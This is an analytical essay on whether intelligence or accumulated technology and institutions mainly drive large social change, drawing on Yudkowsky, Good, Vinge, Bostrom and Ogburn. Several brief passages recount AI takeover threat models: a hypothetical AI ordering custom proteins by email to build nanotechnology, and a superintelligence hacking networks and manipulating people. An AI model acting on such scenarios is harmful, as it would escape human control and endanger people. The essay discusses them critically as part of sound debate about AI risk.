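# Is Intelligence or Technology the Main Driver of Large Social Change?

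## The claim and what its terms mean

In roughly the last ten thousand years, people took up farming, founded states, industrialised and put computers into most workplaces. Writers disagree about what drives changes on that scale. One answer, popular among people who expect artificial intelligence to remake the world, is that intelligence drives them and technology is its product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said in a 2007 conference talk, "Intelligence is the source of technology." He described everything from agriculture to nuclear weapons as a side effect of the last great jump in intelligence, the rise of humanity tens of thousands of years ago. If so, raising intelligence further should matter more than any single invention. Yudkowsky contrasted it with giving soldiers bionic arms, noting that humans did not come to dominate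 the Earth by lifting heavier weights than other species.

The intelligence-first view is that intelligence, more than technology, drives large social change. "Technology" here means tools, machines and techniques, and the practical knowledge needed to make and use them. A large social change is a lasting change in how most people live, work or are governed.

The view's supporters come mostly from two overlapping groups, transhumanists and singularitarians. Transhumanists favour using technology to raise human abilities beyond their present limits. Singularitarians expect smarter-than-human minds to transform the world and want to shape how that happens. Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian", according to *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, then narrowed it to activists who consider it desirable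 to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and work to do so.

### A quarrel among futurists

In that 2000 document, Yudkowsky already distinguished two views of the coming upheaval. In one, accelerating technological progress causes it, and in the other, the existence of greater-than-human intelligence does. He used the second view but still counted people who held the first as singularitarians. He has since called nearly everything he wrote before 2003 obsolete, but he kept this distinction and sharpened it.

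Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of "the singularity" into three schools of thought and distinguished each school's core claim from its bolder "strong" claim.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up. It argues that people expect too little change because they assume the future will bring roughly as much as they have already lived through. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

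Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction author who coined "singularity" in this sense, represents the event-horizon school. This school argues that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so a future with better brains will differ in kind. The strong version adds that nobody can foresee that future at all, just as nobody could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well as it did.

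Yudkowsky put himself in the intelligence-explosion school, with the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in the 1960s that smarter machines would design still smarter ones at an accelerating pace. The school's core claim is the one from the talk, that intelligence makes technology, and it follows that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their extra ability to design better interfaces. The strong version of the claim is that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it.

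Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecast that extends Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's claim that no one can forecast what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts Good's claim that smarter designers would soon make progress faster than Moore's Law predicts.

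Kurzweil's school holds that technology produces more technology, and it sees a thinking machine as a continuation of that trend. Good's school holds that minds produce technology, so a thinking machine would change the cause of the trend. The contrast between intelligence and technology, in the form singularitarians give it, therefore began as a dispute among futurists who all expected enormous change. "The kind of Singularity I work on has little to do with Moore's Law," Yudkowsky wrote on his website. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats the subject at length, he complained that others had written formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic or technological growth, but almost nobody had dealt formally with Good's thesis.

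### Four uses of the word "intelligence"

Intelligence ordinarily means the ability of a mind to learn, reason, plan and solve problems. In these arguments the word has at least four meanings, and the claim that intelligence drives social change differs with each.

The word "intelligence" makes many people think first of the differences between individuals that IQ tests try to measure. In this sense, the intelligence-first view would be that smarter people, or countries with more of them, cause large social changes. Evidence could count against that claim. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites the economist Garett Jones for the finding that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, whereas average national IQ correlates strongly with how well nations do. The national correlation doesn't show which causes which, since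 rich countries also feed and school their children better.

In the talk, Yudkowsky asks his listeners to set this reading aside and think of humans as opposed to chimpanzees, rather than of a college professor. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* makes the same point in reply to two objections. Some people object that intelligence is no match for a gun, but guns didn't grow on trees. Others ask where an AI would get money, but the first humans didn't find banknotes in the forest. On Yudkowsky's reading, the claim is that whatever separates human brains from ape brains explains farms and factories. This claim could also be false, although there is only one such transition to examine and more than brains changed in it. Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, lists upright walking, vocal cords and dexterous hands alongside a brain that can acquire culture, and regards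 minds as collections of tools. Yudkowsky concedes part of the difficulty. *New report*, his announcement of his 2013 paper, lists among its problems how to divide the credit between humans being individually smarter than chimpanzees and a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge.

The case for enhancement uses "intelligence" in both senses. Its evidence is the gap between species, while its proposal is to make minds more intelligent than the smartest people now alive. The evidence may not tell us much about the proposal, which is easy to miss when the same word is used for both.

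AI researchers often use "intelligence" more broadly, to mean the general ability to reach goals. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence (trait)* includes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", alongside psychologists' definitions such as the ability to deal with cognitive complexity. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence in much the same words but adds that no single scale can capture it.

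With this meaning, the intelligence-first view is true by definition. Suppose traders bring steel axes to a people who have only stone ones. They clear more forest, plant more land and feed more children. They can now reach more of their goals in more places, so their "intelligence" has risen, although their minds work no differently. Any tool, law or stroke of luck that helped people remake their world would count as intelligence in the same way, so no historical discovery could show that something else caused the change. When Patel offered the goal-reaching definition in conversation, the other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by that standard, because it defines intelligence as power.

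The economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint in a remark that a reader quotes on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He calls a comprehensive theory of intelligence "pretty much" a comprehensive theory of betterness, and doubts that such a theory would add great power. The reader objects that nobody can specify a mechanism behind everything that makes cars, tea and girlfriends better, but that it is reasonable to look for a mechanism behind intelligent behaviour and try to improve it. That seems right, but it again narrows "intelligence", this time to a mechanism inside a brain or a program, which excludes tools such as axes. Under this narrower definition, the claim can be false.

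Finally, "intelligence" can mean the combined ability of many minds, such as those in a research field, a firm or a whole society. According to the reading-group notes *SRG 4*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* includes organisations among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Hanson thinks we have already taken that route. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), he argued that firms are superintelligences and that they improve only slowly. In a 2026 essay on what more intelligence will achieve, the economics blogger Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. No one at Zeiss knows the whole process, because it relies on countless small tricks spread over many employees, who each know a different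 set.

Numbers alone do not guarantee this kind of ability. Yudkowsky cites the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a crowd that chose its moves together over the internet, as a sign that human minds add up inefficiently. The claim can again be tested, by checking whether larger or better-connected groups invent more. Assigning credit is harder, because Zeiss's abilities depend on its employees' brains, on decades of inherited technique and on the organisation that keeps those employees working together. Each camp in this dispute could therefore credit the mirror to the cause it favours.

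### Three meanings of "main driver"

"Main driver" is just as ambiguous. It may mean something that all change depends on. In that sense Yudkowsky is plainly right, since there would be no ploughs or parliaments without human minds. But ploughs and parliaments also depend on oxygen and edible plants, and because this kind of dependence is all or nothing, it gives no way to rank them against minds.

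John Stuart Mill asked what could justify calling one necessary factor the cause and the rest mere background. Biologists face the same difficulty, because a gene does nothing without the rest of the cell, yet geneticists explain traits by genes. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, defended this practice by focusing on what actually differed. In the classical fruit-fly experiments, many things could have altered the flies' eye colour, but only one gene varied among the flies studied, and its variation accounted for all the variation in colour. Waters called such a factor the actual difference maker, as opposed to a merely potential one, and held that its special status is a fact about the flies that does not depend on the scientist's interests.

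Applied to history, the "main driver" in this second sense is whatever differed between the societies that changed and those that did not, or between one society before and after. Most historians use this meaning, but it faces an objection. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts that the gene is the difference maker once somebody has chosen the population. But that choice partly determines which cause counts. Removing a certain protein would change eye colour too, and the protein is excluded only because every fly in that experiment had it. *Causal selection in context* (2025) goes further, arguing that the aims of an explanation and the causes it picks out depend on each other.

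The objection is serious for the question of intelligence. Among human societies of the last few centuries, inborn brainpower varies little compared with tools, books and laws, so those appear to account for the differences between societies. If the comparison includes troops of chimpanzees, brains vary enormously. Yudkowsky and an economic historian can both be right about what made the difference, because they have chosen different populations to compare.

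Under the remaining meaning, the main driver is whatever would change society most if someone altered it now. A factor that has hardly varied in the past may still have a large effect if altered, as the protein did in flies that all had it. Singularitarians have their strongest case here, because history contains no minds well above the human range and so cannot show that such minds would achieve little. Some evidence on this question has recently begun to arrive. *The Power of Intelligence* lists feats that would sound absurd if anyone promised them all at once, including proving the Riemann hypothesis and curing cancer and ageing. AI has made progress on the mathematics, where Smith reports that a model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, but there is still no cure for cancer or ageing. Smith thinks machines smarter than people already exist, yet he finds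 daily life and employment much as they were. He treats intelligence as one factor of production among many, though he still expects large gains in productivity.

### The steam engine, three ways

The steam engine ultimately depended on human intelligence, but also on coal, iron and atmospheric pressure.

It is harder to say what was different when steam began to change society. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine in the first century AD, but it was a hollow ball that jets of steam set spinning, and it did no useful work. Conscious Entities' *It’s not Intelligence* (2016) uses him as an example of an inventor who also needed the right technology to be available. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. By then natural philosophers had come to understand air pressure, which they did only in the 1600s, metalwork had improved, and there were deep coal mines that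 flooded and had cheap fuel at the pithead. More gifted individuals don't obviously belong on that list. But much of the science can't explain why eighteenth-century Britain differed from its neighbours on the continent, because they shared it. That leaves coal prices, patent law and the supply of skilled mechanics as the main candidates. Patel favours the mechanics. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had a great many people like him, and Patel thinks that helped it build an empire. His example separates two of the meanings of intelligence, since ability did much more for the country, on Patel's account, than it did for Trevithick himself.

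To look for the lever, we can picture changing one thing in Britain in 1769, the year James Watt patented a much more efficient steam engine. Making Watt cleverer would probably not have helped much. He had the design, but for several years he lacked a cylinder bored accurately enough to hold steam, until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore one. Boring was the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, which limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Someone who believes intelligence is the main driver can answer that a cleverer Wilkinson would have built the machine sooner, though there is no way to test this.

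### The rival positions and the points in dispute

Two other camps contest the intelligence-first view. The first thinks accumulated tools and knowledge matter most. It argues that people can do so much because each generation inherits what earlier ones worked out, whereas animals make tools but "don't collectively remember", a phrase of Smith's that DeLong (2025) quotes with approval in *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?* The second camp thinks the main driver is institutions and power, meaning the laws, organisations and settled practices that govern how people deal with one another. In its view, these determine which ideas people develop, who may use them and who gains.

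Five questions of fact divide the camps:

1. Did humans become dominant because of larger and better brains, or because they could share and build on culture?
2. When people have become more intelligent, through better nutrition or schooling for instance, did their societies change as a result?
3. Does discovery wait mainly on better thinking, or on experiments that take their own time however clever the experimenter?
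4. Can greater intelligence go on raising itself, or does each further step cost more than the last one gave?
5. How quickly does a new capability, once it exists, change economies and institutions?

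## The case for intelligence as the main driver

Supporters of the intelligence-first view have mostly argued for it in talks and short essays, a piece at a time. Put together in its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Minds make tools, money and institutions.
2. The step from ape minds to human minds made all of these possible.
3. Innate human ability has changed little since then.
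4. Technology can now raise mental ability, by improving human brains or by building artificial minds.

Supporters conclude that the arrival of smarter minds should be compared to the rise of humans, because the steam engine is too small a precedent. The engine gave more power to people whose brains were much like those of the first farmers, while smarter minds would change the intelligence behind new inventions.

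The philosopher Nick Bostrom made most of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short reply to the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what would change everything. He wrote that people owe their dominance to the ingenuity of their brains, and that every invention and theory has passed through a human intellect. He added that brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization" and that, unlike the speed of light, it is not fixed.

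The argument needs that last claim. The four premises show that civilisation depends on human minds, but not that better minds would speed it up. A car needs a driver who can see, but a driver with twice the normal eyesight doesn't arrive any sooner. The conclusion follows only if brain power is the bottleneck.

### How the argument developed

Good (1959) described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, which predates the paper usually cited for the idea. He wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science, and the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

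Three years later, Good (1962) described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but from there a baby Newton would cost only slightly extra. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. If machines turned out to have a ceiling, he expected explosive progress to depend on "specially bred men and women", who might find a way past it. Human enhancement has therefore been part of the argument almost from the start. The argument also met early doubt from an editor of the volume, who added a note that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long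 time, and gave psychical research as the example.

The famous version of the argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the passage without that proviso.) Most of the reasoning follows from the definition, but the certainty of an explosion does not, because a better designer might produce only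 slightly better designs. Writers have since built models of self-improvement to find out whether an explosion or slight improvement is more likely.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He wrote that animals can solve problems and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads and drop the bad ones before acting, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such tests at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from other animals. Without superhuman minds, he expected more technology to produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

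Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it alone, or a large network and its users might achieve it together. People might become superhuman by linking themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge called the routes that build on people intelligence amplification. He thought they were probably much easier than pure AI, since a human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He reckoned that by 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Because the workstation is technology, the example also shows how hard it is to separate intelligence and technology as possible drivers of social change. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer path, but one reader of his draft pointed out that it could create a "rather sinister elite".

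Faster thinking might not be enough for a change on this scale. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after the equivalent of a thousand years. He called a mind like ours but much faster "weakly superhuman", and used "strong superhumanity" for one that differs from ours in more than speed. The comparison with the rise of humans depends on the strong kind, because humans differ from other apes in more than how fast they think.

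In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky defended the second premise with a story. Five million years ago, predators had claws, their prey had shells or venom, and neither side was winning. Then creatures appeared with soft fingers, too weak to break a tree. An observer would have been sure that they could never work steel, since their bodies can't produce enough heat to melt metal. Altering DNA would have seemed even more absurd, because fingers are far too big to handle a molecule. The observer's mistake is to consider only what the creatures can do directly. People learned to alter DNA through a long chain of tools, each of which helped to make the next. Good and Vinge had stressed how fast greater intelligence would work, and Yudkowsky added how much it could achieve from an unpromising start. His story also supports his opponents' case, since the chain took thousands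 of generations and no one person completed all of it.

In her 2009 talk *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name), split the argument into separate claims. She began with "Intelligence can radically transform the world" and only then claimed that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, so someone can accept the first claim and doubt the other. Her 2012 survey with Luke Muehlhauser, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, supported the fourth premise in more detail. It listed advantages that a machine mind would have over a brain, including room for more hardware, signals that travel far faster than nerve impulses, and software that can copy and edit itself. Copying may matter most because, as Bostrom had noted, each copy would start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated, while a human child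 spends years at school learning a small part of what earlier generations knew.

According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and people's fate would depend in the same way on a machine that surpassed them in intelligence. Gorillas' strength doesn't help them, because people used their intelligence to invent bulldozers, an example from Oxford University Press's description of the book. People have an advantage that gorillas lacked, because they can act first and try to choose the machine's goals.

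Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, drew a bleaker conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies the book's first explicit premise as the claim that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. As evidence that intelligence is this powerful, the book's online supplement *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* notes that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry in the last thirty years, while chimpanzees have won none.

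In *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who understood intelligence deeply enough could create and shape it. In the later book, he and Soares argue that companies can create it without understanding it, just as people made fire before they knew any chemistry. They use "intelligence" as a label for something people have observed but can't yet explain, and apply it to anything very good at predicting and steering the world.

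Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this builds the conclusion into the premise. Defining intelligence as the ability to reach goals has the same problem. Google Maps, for example, can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic. The objection is right about the definition, but the Nobel Prizes are still a real difference between two species, whatever we call its cause. They don't show which human trait produced that difference.

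Good's 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Sixty years later, Yudkowsky and Soares also believed such a machine would be powerful, but they advised against building one.

### Success, guns and money

*The Power of Intelligence* also answers three common objections. One is that success takes more than intelligence. People who say this tend to be thinking of book smarts, and of chess grandmasters who lack social skills. Yudkowsky replies that social skills reside in the brain too. Sotala, in *Why care about artificial intelligence?*, quotes a longer list from him that adds enthusiasm, education, musical talent and rationality, all of them cognitive. Bostrom also uses the word "intelligence" broadly, to cover creativity, social intuition and wisdom. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a very intelligent machine would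 be hopeless with people. But education fits the list less well, because even if it is stored in the brain, it comes from other people, who got most of it from people before them.

Yudkowsky answers the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that intelligence produced the gun. The objection fits a single encounter, in which an unarmed genius will probably lose to a gunman, while his reply fits a longer contest, in which a species that can invent guns will defeat one that can't. Whether an AI would be more like the genius or the species depends on how much time it has and what resources it can acquire in that time. MIRI expects a superintelligence to break into computer networks, use their processing power for research, and manipulate people, all faster than anyone could respond.

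The third objection is that a machine would have no money. Yudkowsky points out that people had none either until they imagined it into existence, and that it exists only because they keep believing in it. Presumably, minds that can invent money can also find ways to earn it. But his account of money also supports the view that institutions matter most, because a currency has value only while many people accept it, and no single mind, however intelligent, can bring that about by thinking.

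A program also has no hands, and in his 2007 talk Yudkowsky described a hypothetical way around that. The AI works out how proteins fold and emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order. The proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which builds another machine, and within days the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. The scenario depends on a laboratory, an email system and a courier service that society already provides, and it leaves almost no time for anything to go wrong.

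### A drug that makes everyone 1% better

Improving human minds is the less dramatic half of the fourth premise. In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a piece for the Nature podcast, Bostrom (2008) argued that scientists undervalue advances that speed up other people's research. General relativity did this for cosmologists but is of little use to a geneticist. Statistics and the microscope help in many more fields. He thought nothing would help more widely than a human brain that works better.

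Bostrom imagined a cheap, completely safe drug that improves all-round mental performance by 1%. Anyone who took it would hardly notice. But suppose that all the world's scientists took it, and that there are 10 million of them. Science would speed up about as much as if it had gained 1% more scientists:

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

The drug's inventor would then contribute 100,000 times as much each year as the average scientist. Even Einstein or Darwin at their peak could not match that. This figure excludes the benefits of better thinking among engineers, schoolchildren and politicians.

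This assumes that 1% better thinking produces 1% more research. Suppose that scientists in every field spend half their working time waiting for experiments that no drug can speed up. Their output would rise by only about 0.5%, and the drug would be equivalent to adding 50,000 scientists. The estimate could also be too low, if small differences in ability decide who makes the big discoveries. It is also unclear what a 1% improvement in mental performance would mean. IQ scores only place people relative to one another, so someone who scores 101 is not 1% smarter than someone who scores 100.

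The other assumption is that 1% more research produces 1% more progress. It may produce less, because scientists duplicate one another's work and make the easier discoveries first. If progress grew with the square root of research effort, 1% more effort would yield about 0.5% more progress, since √1.01 is roughly 1.005. The drug would still be equivalent to 100,000 additional scientists, but each would add only about half as much as the average scientist does today.

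Even a tenth of Bostrom's figure would be an excellent return on one cheap drug, so his case for studying enhancement still holds after these corrections. But a 1% speed-up in science would not transform society, and nobody has found such a drug yet. MIRI's evidence that biologists can raise cognitive ability comes from mice, whose memory improved when researchers increased the activity of a gene called NR2B.

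Claims about larger social changes require much larger increases in intelligence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In principle, such AI wouldn't have to be smarter than today's scientists if there were enough of it. But the claim would then depend on the number of AI researchers, and the comparison with the step from apes to humans would support it less directly.

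### Why supporters don't count it as one more invention

Most inventions do one kind of job, but intelligence produces inventions in every field. Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence* describes it as a single trick that tamed fire, cultivated wheat, cured smallpox and built aeroplanes. He thinks this range makes intelligence harder to believe in than a rocket to Mars, which people can at least picture. He mentions venture capitalists who ask how MIRI would commercialise a true AI, as if it were a product for a particular market.

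Intelligence can also be used to improve intelligence. Newcomen's steam engine could not design Watt's, but people with better brains could work on improving brains. Yudkowsky calls this a tipping point, and in his talk compared it to a pen balanced on one end, which falls over once it tilts even slightly.

Other inventions have some of the same properties. The scientific method works in every field, and engineers use computers to design better computers. Supporters reply that these inventions improve what people do with their brains without changing the brain itself. A modern scientist has far better methods than the first farmers had, but the same kind of prefrontal cortex and cerebellum. By that distinction, enhancement has to mean a change in the mind itself, but supporters don't always use the term that way. Bostrom lists peer review and the patent system among the ways to improve collective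 intelligence. *Smart Policy*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), counts the World Wide Web and email among the most powerful cognitive enhancements so far. On that usage, tools and institutions count as intelligence, just as the steel axes did under the goal-reaching definition.

### Where the rival camps attack

The camp that puts accumulated tools and knowledge first mainly disputes the second premise. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, says in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that people's cultural capacities "didn't just pop up as a byproduct of intelligence". He argues that natural selection favoured them in their own right. If so, the great step was at least partly an improvement in learning from others, and a mind with more raw ability might not repeat it. This camp accepts the third premise but argues that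 it weakens the conclusion, because something that hardly changed cannot easily explain ten thousand years of change. The economist Brad DeLong questions whether the fourth premise describes anything new, arguing in *Anthology Intelligence* that humanity's collective brain is already a superintelligence.

Those who see institutions and power as the main drivers dispute the first premise. They agree that minds make institutions, but say that institutions also make minds effective. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, write that cultural evolution can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" through political, legal and scientific institutions, which encourage some ways of thinking and suppress others. Those who favor institutions also have reason to doubt Bostrom's claim that brain power is the limit, because a badly governed country can waste most of its talent.

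Other critics accept the first three premises but question how far the fourth holds. They doubt that each gain in intelligence would be enough to produce the next, or that better thinking would help much where experiments are slow. An economist who expects new capabilities to spread slowly can accept all four premises and still think the steam engine, which took decades to reach most British factories, is the better precedent.

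## The case for accumulated tools and knowledge

In the last ice age, people made tools from flint and bone, and by 1922 they had cars, telephones and steel mills. The sociologist William Ogburn (1922) concluded in *Social Change* that better brains probably couldn't explain the difference, because inherited ability had hardly changed in that time.

Ogburn complained that earlier writers had confused "original nature" with culture. By original nature he meant the physical and mental equipment that people inherit biologically. By culture he meant everything people learn or receive from earlier generations, including tools, languages, laws and beliefs. A baby born today and one born 25,000 years ago would have much the same original nature, but only today's baby would grow up among books and engines.

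His evidence for constant ability came mainly from bones. Two skulls of the Cro-Magnon people, who lived in Europe during the last ice age, had capacities of 1,550 and 1,590 cubic centimetres, compared with a modern average of 1,450 to 1,500. He also looked at how fast living things change, citing the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory, which had examined at least ten million fruit flies and found mutations only rarely.

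Neither piece of evidence is strong. Ogburn admitted that bones are a poor guide to mental ability, and geneticists now know that every baby carries dozens of new mutations. His best argument is that Japan took over much of Western culture within a few decades. A helpful mutation takes many generations to spread through a population, so biological evolution can't explain a change that fast. It is reasonable to guess that mental ability has stayed constant since the ice age, but nobody has proved it. Ogburn counted four generations to a century and put the period at 100,000 generations, but the correct figure for 25,000 years is about 1,000. The smaller number helps his case because it leaves less time for evolution.

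The argument covers only inherited ability. Ogburn agreed that training makes people more able, but he counted that gain as part of culture. A supporter of the intelligence-first view could count it as a rise in intelligence, since educated people often reason and solve problems better.

Ogburn thought that new technology could explain large social changes without any change in human nature. He attributed changes in the family, for example, to steam-powered industry, the growth of cities, paid work for women and birth control. The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan summarised this part of the theory in the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* (1959). On this account, technology in modern times usually changes first, and institutions adjust after a delay that Ogburn called cultural lag.

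Ogburn also imagined sending modern Europeans back to the ice age without their culture or anything they had learned. He saw no good reason to think they would progress faster than the people who really lived then. In a 1924 review of the book, also titled *Social Change*, the psychologist Floyd Allport predicted that engineers, chemists and mechanics left empty-handed in a land without industry could build "a creditable civilization" in a few years. Both predictions could be right, because Allport's engineers have lost their tools but not their training. Together, the two examples suggest that knowledge matters more than tools or inborn talent.

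### How inventions build on one another

Inventors mostly combine things that already exist. The telegraph used electricity, coils, batteries and circuits, which were already familiar. Its sounder and code were newer, but they had forerunners in the electric bell and the alphabet. Nobody could have built a streetcar from ice-age materials, however much people wanted faster transport. Parents have always wanted to keep their babies alive, but for most of history they lacked the medicine to do it. Ogburn therefore called the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention a half-truth, and said that the existing culture is the mother of invention.

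If inventors build on existing inventions, a larger stock should produce more new ones. Ogburn compared this to compound interest, where each year's interest joins the principal and earns interest itself. Suppose a society has 100 techniques and that every century it adds one new technique for every ten it already has. It adds 10 in the first century. After 50 centuries, its stock is

100 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 11,700

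and in the next century it adds about 1,170 more. That is more than a hundred times as many as in the first century, even though its people are no cleverer.

Ogburn offered the comparison as a standard to measure history against, and he listed several ways in which history departs from it:

- People lose some techniques. Some islanders in Melanesia, for example, reportedly lost the canoe.
- Units of money are all alike, but inventions are not. The steam engine led to a whole host of others, while the steam turbine led to far fewer.
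- Growth therefore comes in jumps, often with quieter periods between them.
- The rate varies with other things, such as the size of the population and how hostile people are to new ideas.

He also doubted that anyone could measure the curve properly. Records of recent inventions are more complete, so a list of inventions by date will seem to show acceleration even where there was none. A formula that fitted the past might not hold in the future.

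The comparison applies best to what Ogburn called material culture, meaning physical objects and the knowledge of how to make and use them. Material culture is close to what "technology" means here. Customs tend to replace one another rather than accumulate, and he thought organised religion might even have shrunk.

According to Duncan's summary, growth also accelerates because a larger stock of techniques allows more combinations. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and 20 make 190, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Invention would grow much faster than compound interest if every pair were useful, but most are useless, and somebody has to find the good ones. The intelligence-first side can argue that better minds would help most in this search, and would help more as the number of combinations grew.

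### The 148 duplicate inventions

If the existing stock of knowledge makes an invention possible, several people should sometimes make it at about the same time. Ogburn's book includes a list he compiled with Dorothy Thomas of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier predicted the position of Neptune within a year of each other. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other.

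Sometimes the shared background is easy to find. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly points out that Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's book on population. Kelly thinks that if Darwin had died on his famous voyage, people would now celebrate Wallace as the theory's sole discoverer.

The list persuaded many sociologists. According to the sociologist Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, they came to accept that discoveries are "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. The second condition matters because tools lead to discoveries only when people use them.

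Ogburn acknowledged the list's weaknesses. It came largely from histories of science, and many of its entries were disputed. One person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's, as with Laplace's and Kant's theories of how the solar system formed. In some entries the dates are far apart. The list credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later. Gregor Mendel worked out basic laws of heredity in 1865, and three other scientists reached them only in 1900. Mendel's case supports both sides, because he was 35 years ahead of everyone else but his work had little effect until other biologists were ready to use it.

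Allport objected that Ogburn didn't list the inventions that only one person had made. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether duplicates are common or rare. Ogburn had already argued that the list would mean little, because once an invention is widely known, nobody has any reason to make it again. He was right that a single inventor doesn't prove that no one else could have done it, but that also means the number of duplicates can't show what share of all inventions were inevitable. Ogburn was unsure about the wheel, which people had probably invented only once, although many societies had logs to roll and animals to pull loads.

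The list shows that many famous inventions did not depend on one particular genius, but it doesn't show that anyone could have made them. Allport pointed out that someone still has to have enough ability to come up with the idea. Galileo appears in seven of the 148 entries and Newton in five. Their education and fame may partly explain this, but it is hard to believe that ability had nothing to do with it. Ogburn agreed that inventors come from the upper part of the range of ability. He added that every generation has an upper part, so a society can keep producing inventors without becoming cleverer on average.

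A small calculation shows why the list can't settle how much ability matters. Suppose that the tools for some discovery now exist, that 20 people are able to make it, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

so the average wait is about five and a half years. If one of the 20 dies, the wait grows by only about three months. If all 20 become more able and their chances double to 2%, the wait falls to about three years. So each scientist can be easy to replace even though a general rise in ability would speed up discovery a great deal. But if a necessary tool is missing, everyone's chance is zero, and doubling it changes nothing.

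### What constant ability does and doesn't prove

Supporters of the intelligence-first view can accept all of Ogburn's facts. A factor that never varied can't explain why one century differed from another. But we can't infer from this what would happen if the factor did vary, just as we couldn't with the protein that all the laboratory flies shared.

Allport made a related complaint in a footnote, calling it "bad logic" to ignore a stable cause while looking for less basic ones that vary. The complaint is unfair if the aim is to explain why history changed course, since only something that varied can explain a change. But it is a good warning to anyone predicting what more intelligence would do.

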